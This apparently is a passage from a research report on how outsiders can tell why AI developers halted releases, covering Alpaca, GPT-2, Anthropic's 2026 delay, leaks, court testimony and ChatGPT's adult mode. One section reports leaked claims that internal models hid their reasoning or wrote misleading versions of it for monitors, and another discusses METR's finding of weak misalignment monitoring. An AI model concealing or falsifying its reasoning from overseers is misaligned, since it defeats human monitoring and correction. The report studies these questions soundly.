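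The spokesperson explained why the web page was edited, but not why the model was missing. Still, there is no public evidence that anyone objected to Claude 3.5 Opus on safety grounds, and Amodei had offered ordinary reasons why models run late. According to The Decoder, he thinks the hardest parts of the work are usually things like software development and making models run faster, and that a model's personality can change unpredictably between versions. Outsiders can compare several rival explanations for the shelving of ChatGPT's "adult mode", but for Claude 3.5 Opus they have little beyond the company's own statements, which it could have made whether or not it was hiding an objection.

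In 2023, Stanford University researchers made the language model Alpaca by further training Meta's LLaMA model on 52,000 examples, for less than $600. They put a demonstration online and took it down about a week later. Chappidi and Singh cite the case as evidence that cost can be a stronger reason than ethics to withdraw a system. They write that critics had raised concerns about misinformation, but a Stanford spokesperson's public statement discussed only the cost of maintaining the model.

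Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) gave more reasons in a note added to *Alpaca*, their announcement of the model. They wrote that the demonstration had mostly achieved its goal of sharing the research, and that they were taking it down "given the hosting costs and the inadequacies of our content filters". Futurism quotes the spokesperson giving The Register, a technology news site, the same explanation word for word. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) also reports the costs and the filters, and dates the shutdown to 21 March.

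Alpaca was therefore withdrawn after release, for a mix of stated reasons, and is not an example of an averted deployment explained as a product choice. When Taori and colleagues launched the demonstration, they had already written that they had not designed adequate safety measures and that the model was not ready for general use. They gave examples of its mistakes, such as naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

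Readers have summarized the same sentence differently. Chappidi and Singh mentioned the costs and left out the filters, while Futurism reported both but called safety the more important concern, though the sentence does not rank the two reasons. A researcher who collects such cases should therefore check the developer's exact words, because a summary can make a mixed explanation seem purely commercial or more principled than it was.

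### GPT-2 and the charge of publicity

The best-known early announcement that a developer was holding a system back came from OpenAI in February 2019. The company described GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text, but declined to release the full version because it worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam on a large scale. OpenAI released a much smaller version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

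Many researchers were scornful of OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2. Anima Anandkumar, who worked at Nvidia and the California Institute of Technology, accused OpenAI of hyping its work, spreading fear and making the results harder to reproduce. Newspapers covered GPT-2 far more widely than they usually covered new language models at the time, which gave some support to the charge of hype.

OpenAI replied that it was experimenting with a more careful way of publishing AI research. It had acknowledged in February that other groups could reproduce the model. OpenAI argued that holding it back would limit who did so at first and give people time to discuss the consequences. Two computer scientists from Brown University released a replica in August. When OpenAI published the full model in November, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

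This result does not settle the argument, because critics could take it as proof that GPT-2 was never dangerous, while OpenAI could answer that the delay gave people time to prepare. The two motives are also compatible, since a company can enjoy publicity for a decision it made out of real concern.

The announcement is strong evidence that OpenAI held back a finished model, because anyone could examine that model nine months later. It is weaker evidence of why the company did so, and OpenAI did not say whether a particular person had argued against the release.

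### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

Amodei published a more detailed announcement on 30 November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for US legislation on advanced AI and presented Anthropic's recent actions as a demonstration that it believed in them. StanislavKrym (2026) quoted the main passage on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It mainly wanted time to improve the security around the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions and values.

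Amodei added that the delay was not due to any safety or security incident, or to a credible concern that one had occurred. This is a narrow claim, because incidents had led Anthropic to pause some of its training earlier in the year. Those incidents could have persuaded the company that it needed higher standards, even if no new incident caused the November delay.

The six-week delay concerned training, so it was not itself an averted deployment. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei on two other decisions that come closer. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, and pushed back some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the software that detects harmful requests. It had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its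 monitoring. The release pause had no end date, so it fits the definition of an averted deployment for as long as it lasts.

Some news reports treated these decisions as one. CyberScoop reported that the company was pausing the release of its latest model and linked this to the six weeks. Nolan (2026) correctly described a delay in training, but the headline was *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. A researcher who relied on headlines would record a six-week delay to a launch and could miss the launches that Anthropic had postponed indefinitely.

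In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reported that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He thought this was a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. The group expected more from another of Amodei's measures, an experiment in which Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop its successors. The group estimated that if Anthropic kept this up as AI took over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

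Amodei wrote on behalf of the company and did not say who had argued for the delay, but there were signs of internal pressure. An Anthropic blog post, quoted by Fortune (2026) in September, acknowledged that some senior leaders and many employees had signed a letter calling for greater coordination on the pace of AI development. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, and that a former employee who had resigned over safety concerns spoke at a protest on the day the company's shares began trading. These people were worried about the general speed of development, but there is no public evidence that any of them objected to a particular launch.

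### When an announcement is good evidence

An announcement of restraint is good evidence if a developer that stopped for some other reason would be unlikely to make one. Suppose developers stop 1,000 planned releases in a year, 100 of them mainly because of an internal objection. They announce restraint in 60 of those 100 cases and hide the objection in the other 40. They also claim to have acted for safety in 180 of the 900 cases with a different main reason.

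The public would then hear of 240 safety decisions, more than twice the true number, and still miss 40 of the real ones. Only a quarter of the announcements would be accurate. If stronger penalties or easier detection led developers to make only 18 false claims, 60 of the 78 announcements, or 77%, would be accurate. The public would still not hear of the other 40 decisions, because penalties for false claims don't give developers a reason to disclose real ones.

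A developer's sacrifices are one reason to believe its announcement. Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and, according to Nolan, was moving more than 100 others. These are real sacrifices, though much of the work would help a company that needed better security anyway.

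Announcing restraint can also help a developer hire. Amodei writes that many people have joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic. He regards this as a way to make other companies behave better.

Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its stock market debut and shortly after a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that its shares closed 15.9% higher that day. Investors did not punish the company, but they may not have been rewarding it for the delay either, because rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend.

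Specific claims are harder to reinterpret later. Anthropic named the stage of work it had delayed, the months affected and the improvements it wanted. If the company began pretraining in December, or in January without better security, the announcement would be false or the promise broken. In the passage about postponed releases, Amodei did not say which models were affected, how many launches had moved or how far the classifiers fell short, so almost any later launch would be consistent with his account.

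Even a specific claim is of limited use if outsiders cannot check it. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be moving to later stages of training as already planned. Another replied that if the company were using the announcement as cover, an employee would probably expose it. That is a reasonable hope, but the employee would have to know that the schedule had not changed and be willing to risk her job by saying so.

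Anthropic's embedded evaluators are a more dependable check. The company has given outside organisations, including the nonprofit METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio, access to its models similar to what its employees have. An evaluator free to publish could confirm whether pretraining had stopped. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune in September that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down.

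The law also discourages false announcements to some extent. SB 53's ban on misleading statements can apply to announcements about catastrophic risk. Now that its shares trade, Anthropic can also be liable to investors for material misstatements. A regulator or shareholder would still need evidence that an announcement was false.

Timing matters because a developer that speaks first reveals something outsiders may not have noticed. OpenAI told the public about the full GPT-2 before outsiders knew the model existed, and few people would have noticed that Anthropic's pretraining had started late. By contrast, Stanford's researchers explained the end of a demonstration after users could see it was gone, and Anthropic's spokesperson was answering questions about a model that had failed to appear.

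Outsiders cannot easily refute an early announcement about something they would never have discovered on their own. Early disclosure is most convincing when outsiders can later check the claims, as they could after OpenAI released the full GPT-2.

An announcement may also describe a decision that does not last. The Next Web's 2026 timeline of Anthropic's conduct records that the company withheld its most powerful model from the public and then released it, all within six months. The announcement could have been sincere, because safeguards can improve in that time. But a researcher who recorded an averted deployment when the decision was announced would have to correct the entry after the release.

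### What the public text leaves out

Companies can face legal liability for what they put in formal documents, so one might expect these to be more complete than blog posts. US-listed companies must disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested how well these disclosures match the harms AI systems cause. They collected 9,001 incidents from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the event.

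They sorted incidents and filings into the same 24 types of risk and checked whether the company had disclosed the relevant type.

| | Disclosed before the incident | Not disclosed before |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed at the next filing | 845 | 99 |
| Not disclosed at the next filing | 7 | 950 |

In half of the cases, the company did not disclose the type of risk involved before or after the incident. Companies disclosed risks much more often when a failure could cost them money. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Alphabet, for example, had warned investors about the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

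The matching was generous, because a general warning about AI errors could count as disclosure of a particular failure. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%). When a company had already disclosed the type of risk, its next filing usually added nothing about it. However, disclosure has improved. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

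Allmendinger and colleagues compared filings with public records of incidents, so their results do not show what the companies knew privately. They also had to exclude unlisted companies, including OpenAI and, at the time, Anthropic. But if companies rarely report harms that newspapers have already covered, their filings are unlikely to reveal much about harms they prevented. Because much of a drug company's value can depend on one product, it may have to tell investors when it stops a major trial. A cancelled chatbot feature is unlikely to matter that much to a company the size of Alphabet.

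A reviewer with access to unpublished material can sometimes assess what a public document leaves out. METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR considered the risk report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

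METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report could have agreed with METR about the overall risk and still trusted the monitoring too much.

Six weeks after the review, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had limited its staff's use of a frontier model partly to strengthen its monitoring. The review gives that reason some support, because a reviewer with access had already found the monitoring weaker than it looked from outside. METR's criticism may also have given the company a reason to publicise the improvements. METR was assessing a claim about risk, not a decision to launch, so evaluators with similar access would need a different assignment to find out who had objected to a release and whether the objection had stopped it.

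## Leaks, later interviews and court testimony

When a company publicly explains why it stopped a release, it rarely names the person who argued against it. Outsiders learn who it was, if at all, when an insider talks to a reporter, gives an interview years later or testifies under oath. These accounts can include details missing from the files, such as a spoken objection or a chief executive's real reason for the decision. But most of them come out of disputes, and many objections that companies heed never lead to one.

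### Who leaks, and when

An employee who tells a reporter about an unreleased product risks her job and usually breaks a confidentiality agreement. She is most likely to accept that risk if she still hopes to change the decision, or if she has lost the argument and believes people will get hurt. Staff who resign in protest have similar reasons to speak. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (February 2026) reported that an OpenAI researcher had left that week citing ethical concerns, and that other experts were going public with theirs.

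If the chief executive had launched the dosing assistant, its safety engineer would have had a reason to call a reporter, who could have written that the company ignored 14 dangerous answers. The chief executive cancelled it instead, as the engineer wanted. She would now risk her career by talking, and few editors would want a story about a company that listened to its safety engineer.

When an objection succeeds against resistance, someone who wanted to launch, such as the head of product, may complain to a reporter that nervous reviewers stopped a good product. Leaks can therefore reveal some heeded objections, but almost never one that everybody accepted at the first meeting, because then nobody has a grievance.

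The distortion can be large, as the invented company A shows. Its managers overrode 85 objections and heeded 85. Suppose they resisted 15 of the objections they eventually heeded and accepted the other 70 readily. The contested objections are then the 85 they overrode and the 15 they resisted but heeded. If one in five of each group leaks, and none of the other 70 does, reporters will hear of 17 overridden objections and 3 heeded ones. The company will seem to heed 15% of objections when it heeds half. The figure would still be 15% if better-connected reporters heard of twice as many contested objections, 34 overridden and 6 heeded.

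A leak can also change the decision it describes. An employee may talk to the press because she hopes publicity will stop a launch. If the company then cancels it, a researcher cannot easily tell whether managers were responding to her objection or to the press coverage. A story published while the dispute is still going on also records only the state of the dispute at that time.

### Two dozen sources and no decision

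The broadest recent leak about unreleased models appeared on 24 November 2026 in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Citing more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates, Mills reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models were safe to release to the public. The sources said that the models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

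The sources disagreed about what to do. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely. There was also debate over whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. In one version, outsiders would get access only through products for particular fields, such as business, science or mathematics.

Neither company told Mills that it had decided to withhold a particular model. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson also said the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. As Mills reports their replies, neither company disputed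 that the debate was happening.

With so many sources and no denial, the story is strong evidence that people at both companies were arguing about whether to release their best models, but much weaker evidence of how many were worried. "Many employees" could mean thirty or a thousand, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter than those who think their managers handled the question well. Some told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. The headline on the page, which calls the models "too powerful to ever release", also goes further than the story, where that is one side of an unresolved argument.

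Mills does not report an averted deployment. The story names no model whose planned launch either company cancelled, and a model may be unreleased because nobody ever meant to release it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) had described such a case in August. Anthropic's staff were heavily using an internal Model 2, which the company had no current plans to release. Anthropic said Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains without intending to release, which would mean there was no planned launch for anyone to object to.

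A model may also be unreleased because it is delayed. The same month, OpenAI said it was slowing the release of its Astra model. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level in its preparedness framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI told Axios this itself, so outsiders do not always need a leak to learn that a release is in doubt. Around the same time, an unnamed source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) spoke of real concern among researchers, but the source was describing the mood at AI companies after the Hugging Face hack, not an objection to Astra in particular.

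OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, as Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported the next day. The slowdown therefore delayed the deployment but did not avert it. The employees who spoke to Mills in November may likewise have described launches that will go ahead in the spring.

Amodei announced Anthropic's release pause six days after Mills' story, but the timing does not establish that the story or the worried employees caused it. Anthropic's spokesperson had already mentioned a pretraining delay to Mills, so at least some of the slowdown probably began before publication. Amodei also attributed the pause to a need for better misuse classifiers, whereas Mills' sources were mainly worried about controlling the models themselves. Anthropic's limits on its own staff's use of one model fit those worries better, but the dates alone do not establish that the worries led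 to the limits.

### Explanations given years later

Former executives and staff sometimes explain an old decision after leaving the company. They can describe details that the files may not show, such as who was in the room and what someone said on the phone. But hindsight can distort their memories, and they have often joined a competitor or become known for a particular view of their old employer.

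Suppose the clinical adviser in the dosing example moves to a rival, and five years later says on a podcast that she stopped a product that would have killed people. The story makes her look principled and her old employer, now a competitor, look reckless. It could still be true, but the company deleted the chat thread years ago and has little reason to answer questions about a product it never announced.

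A researcher who found the engineers' spreadsheet could check whether the answers were as dangerous as the adviser says. The researcher could also ask the head of product, who wanted the launch. If he agreed that the objection had stopped the launch, his word would count for more than the safety engineer's, because she was on the adviser's side. Lawyers give extra weight to a statement against interest, one that harms the person who makes it, because people seldom invent such things. If the adviser volunteered that the insurance quote had arrived the same week and might have decided the matter, her account of the objection would be more believable, but her claim to have stopped the product would be weaker.

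An interview with Helen Toner shows how these checks can work. Toner was one of the OpenAI directors who fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and the company reinstated him soon afterwards, so she had a reason to justify the firing. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, recalls that Toner said in a 2024 podcast that executives had given the board evidence of Altman "lying and being manipulative in different situations".

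Testimony in a lawsuit later supported part of this. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* from October 2025, Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder and executive, confirmed under oath that he had sent a 52-page memo to the board's independent directors, including Toner. The memo accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and included screenshots, which is the kind of material Toner described.

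The memo is much weaker evidence that the accusations were true. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and that he had not checked several of her claims with the people they concerned. Murati later also criticised Altman under oath. Wherever the memo relied on Murati, agreement among the three former insiders who accused Altman adds little to her word alone.

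### What witnesses said about ChatGPT and GPT-4 Turbo

Both the deposition and Murati's testimony came from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another cofounder, filed in 2024. He claimed that OpenAI had abandoned the charitable mission he had funded it to pursue. The trial took place in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Release decisions came up mainly because Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman had misled his colleagues and the board.

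According to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media*, Toner testified that directors learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from social media, not from the company's leaders. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live, reported that Toner had seen screenshots on Twitter and had not been surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quotes another former director, Shivon Zilis, as saying the board had "voiced extreme concern" that the company had released ChatGPT without any communication with the board. The article notes that Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children.

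If both accounts are right, the directors probably voiced this concern after the launch, too late to stop it. Both witnesses described a complaint about being left out, and neither said that a director had judged ChatGPT too dangerous to release. The testimony is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI overrode an internal objection. It does suggest that objections may be rare partly because directors cannot object to a launch they do not know about.

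The evidence on GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023, concerned the company's Deployment Safety Board, an internal body that reviews new models before release. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no. She had checked with Jason Kwon, a senior lawyer at the company, and found that his account did not match Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board. Peters does not name the model, but Sutskever's memo describes the same disagreement over what Kwon had said, and the lawyer who questioned Sutskever about it connected it to GPT-4 Turbo.

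Sutskever could add little to this. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, he said he didn't know. He also said he had once thought he knew whether Altman supported the review, but realised in hindsight that he had only heard about it second-hand. Researchers rightly prefer documents from the time to later memories. The memo was such a document, but on this point it recorded what Sutskever had believed on Murati's word.

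Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made a stronger claim than either witness. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, he contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Murati's testimony supports the second part but contradicts the first, at least if Molo meant the safety board's review.

Molo also put his version to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour as a nonprofit expert. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming facts that Molo had given him, so his answer is not evidence that OpenAI skipped a review. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers reminded jurors that lawyers' questions and statements are not facts.

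Murati's claim that the review went ahead deserves some weight because it helps OpenAI, a company she had no obvious reason to favour. She now runs a competitor and had just accused Altman of lying. She also told the court that her criticism of Altman was entirely about management, and that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive. But the claim also reflects well on her, because she insisted on the review. OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, so this was a dispute over whether to follow a procedure, not an averted deployment.

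OpenAI and Altman disputed claims that the company was dishonest and neglected safety. Altman testified that he had not tried to deceive the board and that he regretted what he called misunderstandings. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Jeremy Kolter, a safety researcher on OpenAI's board, said that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety, and that about 200 people there worked on safety. He joined the board in August 2024, so he could not speak about either launch from experience as a director. Rosie Campbell, a former member of a safety team, testified that OpenAI had become more focused on commercial products during her years there. Her impression conflicts with Kolter's, but neither is evidence about a particular release.

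OpenAI (2025) also attacked Musk's motives, arguing in its formal answer to the lawsuit that he had left after its other leaders refused to give him control or let his car company, Tesla, absorb OpenAI. This too is a claim by lawyers, although Altman later testified under oath that Musk had demanded control.

On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal. Because the claims were dismissed as late, the court never decided whether Altman had lied about the safety board, and the verdict is not a finding about how OpenAI releases its models.

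### Why lawsuits seldom reach a stopped release

Murati had raised her concern about the safety review and the model had gone through the board, so the matter could have ended there. It became public because she gave screenshots to Sutskever, who put them in a memo to directors. The directors then fired Altman, and when Musk later sued over something else, a magistrate judge ruled that the firing was relevant to his case. If Altman had got on well with his board, the public would probably never have heard about the review.

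An averted deployment is even less likely to reach a court, since it leaves no injured user to sue. Musk could sue because he said OpenAI had misused his donations, but the judge still kept the subject narrow. She told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

In discovery, each side must hand over relevant documents, which can include very private material. The Verge (2026) reports that discovery in this case produced executives' emails, text messages between Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, and entries from the diary of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But lawyers ask for records that bear on their own dispute, so a file on a cancelled launch will come out only if it helps someone prove a point in that dispute.

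The dosing assistant could become public in this way. The company might fire the safety engineer, who could sue and claim she was fired for objecting. Or it might sell a different health product that injures a patient, whose lawyers would request every test the company had run on medical advice. They would find the 14 dangerous answers and use them to argue that the company had known of the risk. In either case, the stopped release becomes public because something else went wrong. A researcher who searched court files for objections that companies had heeded would therefore find them mostly at companies that later hurt a customer or fell out with an employee, and could wrongly conclude that listening to staff does little good.

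If such a case did arise, a lawyer could ask the chief executive under oath why she cancelled the launch, which the company's files would not show because she never wrote it down. Her answer might still be incomplete. When Sutskever testified, he often could not remember what people had said two years earlier, and his lawyer, citing legal privilege, told him not to answer some questions about who held copies of a second memo. The lawyers also used up some of the seven-hour limit on his questioning by arguing over whether the board's conduct was relevant. Many lawsuits settle before any testimony becomes public.

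Conflict also affects what witnesses remember. KTVU reports that Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, told the court about an objection he had raised at a staff meeting in February 2018. Musk was leaving and seemed to want to race towards artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people, and Achiam challenged the plan as unsafe. Musk called him a jackass, and Achiam later received a trophy in the shape of one. The insult and the trophy probably help explain why he still remembered the exchange eight years later, and he might have had nothing to tell the jury if Musk had agreed with him. Achiam also has an interest in OpenAI's reputation, since he holds a stake in the company worth more than $50 million.

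In KTVU's account of his testimony, Altman came closest to discussing a withheld system when he answered a hypothetical question. A lawyer for Microsoft, which has rights to commercialise OpenAI's technology, asked what would happen if OpenAI chose not to sell some of it. Altman replied that if OpenAI found a safety reason to hold back some of its research, Microsoft would not get to sell it either. In the exchange KTVU reports, nobody asked whether OpenAI had ever held back research for that reason, and the answer would not have affected Musk's claim.

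Fear of exposure can also reduce the written record. Sutskever sent his memo about Altman by a form of disappearing email because he feared it would leak, but it still became an exhibit in the case. An executive who has seen a colleague's private memo used in court may prefer to phone the next time she has a concern about a launch.

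## Working out why one launch was stopped: ChatGPT's adult mode

In March 2026 OpenAI indefinitely postponed "adult mode", a planned feature that would have let ChatGPT write erotica for adult users. Outsiders have at best one kind of evidence about most stopped launches, but for this one they can check company statements, leaks and a public timeline against each other. It is fairly clear that people inside OpenAI objected and that the launch then stopped, but much less clear that their objections were the reason.

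### The history of the feature

In the table, "confirmed" means OpenAI or one of its executives stated the fact openly. "Reported" means it comes from journalists, who often relied on unnamed sources. "Inferred" means it follows from other facts.

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 14 October 2025 | Altman announces erotica for verified adults, to start in December | Confirmed |
| December 2025 | OpenAI moves the launch to the first quarter of 2026 | Confirmed |
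| December 2025 | Altman tells staff to put the core of ChatGPT first | Reported |
| January 2026 | OpenAI's well-being advisers unanimously oppose the feature | Reported |
| January to March 2026 | Work on the feature continues | Reported |
| Early March 2026 | OpenAI delays the launch again, without a new date | Confirmed |
| 24 March 2026 | OpenAI closes Sora, its video app | Confirmed |
| 26 March 2026 | OpenAI says adult mode is on hold indefinitely | Confirmed |
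| September 2026 | The feature has no launch date, but OpenAI has not cancelled it | Reported |
| December 2026 | The feature remains unreleased | Inferred from the lack of a launch announcement |

Altman promised the feature in a post on X, with a December start date, according to Roytburg's *Mark Cuban warns that OpenAI's new plan to allow adults-only erotica* (2025). Hours before the post, OpenAI had introduced a council of outside experts on mental health and technology. OpenAI wrote in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) that the council would advise and pose questions, and that the company remained responsible for its own decisions. The advisers could object to a launch but not block one.

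In December, Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, gave the first quarter of 2026 as the new date. WDBO's *ChatGPT's 'adult mode' is expected to debut in 2026* reports that the company wanted to test its age prediction software first. Altman also sent staff a "code red" memo that month, urging them to focus on the core ChatGPT experience until the end of March, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Pushes Back 'Adult Mode' Rollout*.

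The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarises the main account of the advisers' opposition, which the Wall Street Journal reported. At a briefing in January, the advisers argued that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways around the age check. One of them cited users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the advisers that it planned to go ahead despite their concerns.

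Some staff objected too. Futurism reports that Ryan Beiermeister, the vice-president of product policy, told colleagues she opposed the plan. OpenAI later fired her, alleging that she had discriminated against a male employee. She denies this, and OpenAI says her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Her firing is therefore poor evidence of how the company treated her objection.

In early March, OpenAI attributed the delay to product priorities. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* quotes a spokesperson as saying the company wanted to focus on work that was a higher priority for more users, and that "getting the experience right will take more time". The Decoder adds that OpenAI said internal concerns and technical challenges also contributed. That would be an important admission, but the statement Tom's Guide quotes does not include it, and The Decoder's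 short summary may have mixed OpenAI's words with the Journal's findings.

The Financial Times first reported that adult mode was on indefinite hold. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) attributes the news to the company. According to Business Today, a spokesperson confirmed that the feature was on hold with no timeline and said OpenAI would first conduct long-term research into sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* reports that the company also said it wanted to drop "side quests".

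Adult mode is on hold but has not been formally cancelled. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a Brazilian newspaper article, still described the feature as postponed, with no release date. Adult mode counts as an averted deployment as long as it remains on hold.

### Four overlapping explanations

One explanation is that staff and advisers persuaded OpenAI to stop. Besides the advisers' warnings, employees had raised concerns about compulsive use and increasingly extreme content, and some doubted that erotica fitted the company's mission of benefiting humanity. An unnamed former senior employee told the Financial Times that the issue was one reason they left.

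Investors may have mattered more. Some questioned why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", two people familiar with the matter said, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). A recent example of that risk was xAI's chatbot Grok, which had caused a scandal by producing fake nude images of real people, including children. OpenAI was also preparing for a possible stock market listing. Investors are not staff, reviewers or advisers, so their complaints do not count as internal objections, even when they concern the same dangers.

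The product also had technical problems. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and people familiar with the work said that reversing this was difficult. When engineers used data that included sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that the age check at one point misclassified about 12% of under-age users as adults. With around 100 million teenagers using ChatGPT each week, that rate would let in about 12 million. OpenAI replied that its software performed to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof.

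Finally, OpenAI may simply have been returning to its core products. It closed Sora two days before it confirmed the hold, and it was scaling back Instant Checkout, a shopping feature in ChatGPT. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) quotes two outside experts. Gus Hurwitz of the University of Pennsylvania saw mainly "a pure business decision", while Jessica Ji of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology pointed to growing public pressure over child safety and mental health. Both readings are reasonable, but neither expert claimed to know what OpenAI's managers had discussed.

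Several news sites summarised the same Financial Times report, and their accounts of the cause differ. Business Today separates what the spokesperson confirmed from what unnamed people said. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* reports that investors' criticism and internal resistance were reportedly decisive. The AI-generated summary in the OECD incident monitor's entry, *OpenAI Halts Launch of Explicit Content Chatbot Amid Risk Concerns* (2026), states without qualification that OpenAI suspended the plan because of internal criticism and the concerns of employees and investors. A researcher who counted these as independent confirmations would be counting one newspaper's sources several times.

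### Process tracing and its four tests

Process tracing is a method for judging rival explanations of a single event. The researcher works out what evidence should exist if each explanation were true, then checks for it. In *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997), Stephen Van Evera sorted these predictions by two properties. A prediction is certain if the explanation could hardly be true without it, and unique if it would not follow from any rival explanation. Combining these properties gives four tests, which the case of the dosing assistant can illustrate.

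A **hoop test** checks for something that must be true if an explanation is correct, but could also be true if it is wrong. If the safety engineer's objection stopped the launch, she must have objected before the chief executive cancelled it. An objection dated a week after the cancellation would rule the explanation out, but an earlier one wouldn't prove it, because the chief executive might have cancelled over the cost of insurance anyway.

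A **smoking-gun test** looks for evidence that other explanations don't predict, but that may not exist even if the explanation being tested is true. An email from the chief executive saying "I am cancelling this because of what the engineer told me" would nearly prove the case. Its absence would mean little, since the engineer gave the news in person.

A **straw-in-the-wind test** checks a prediction that is neither certain nor unique. If the chief executive had seemed worried after the safety review, that would slightly support the view that the objection stopped the launch, but she could have been worried about money.

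A **doubly decisive test** confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. If the company always recorded the true reason for a cancellation in a signed form, reading that form would be such a test.

Later methodologists restated the tests as probabilities. The figures below are illustrative, and each row starts from a 50% chance that the explanation is true.

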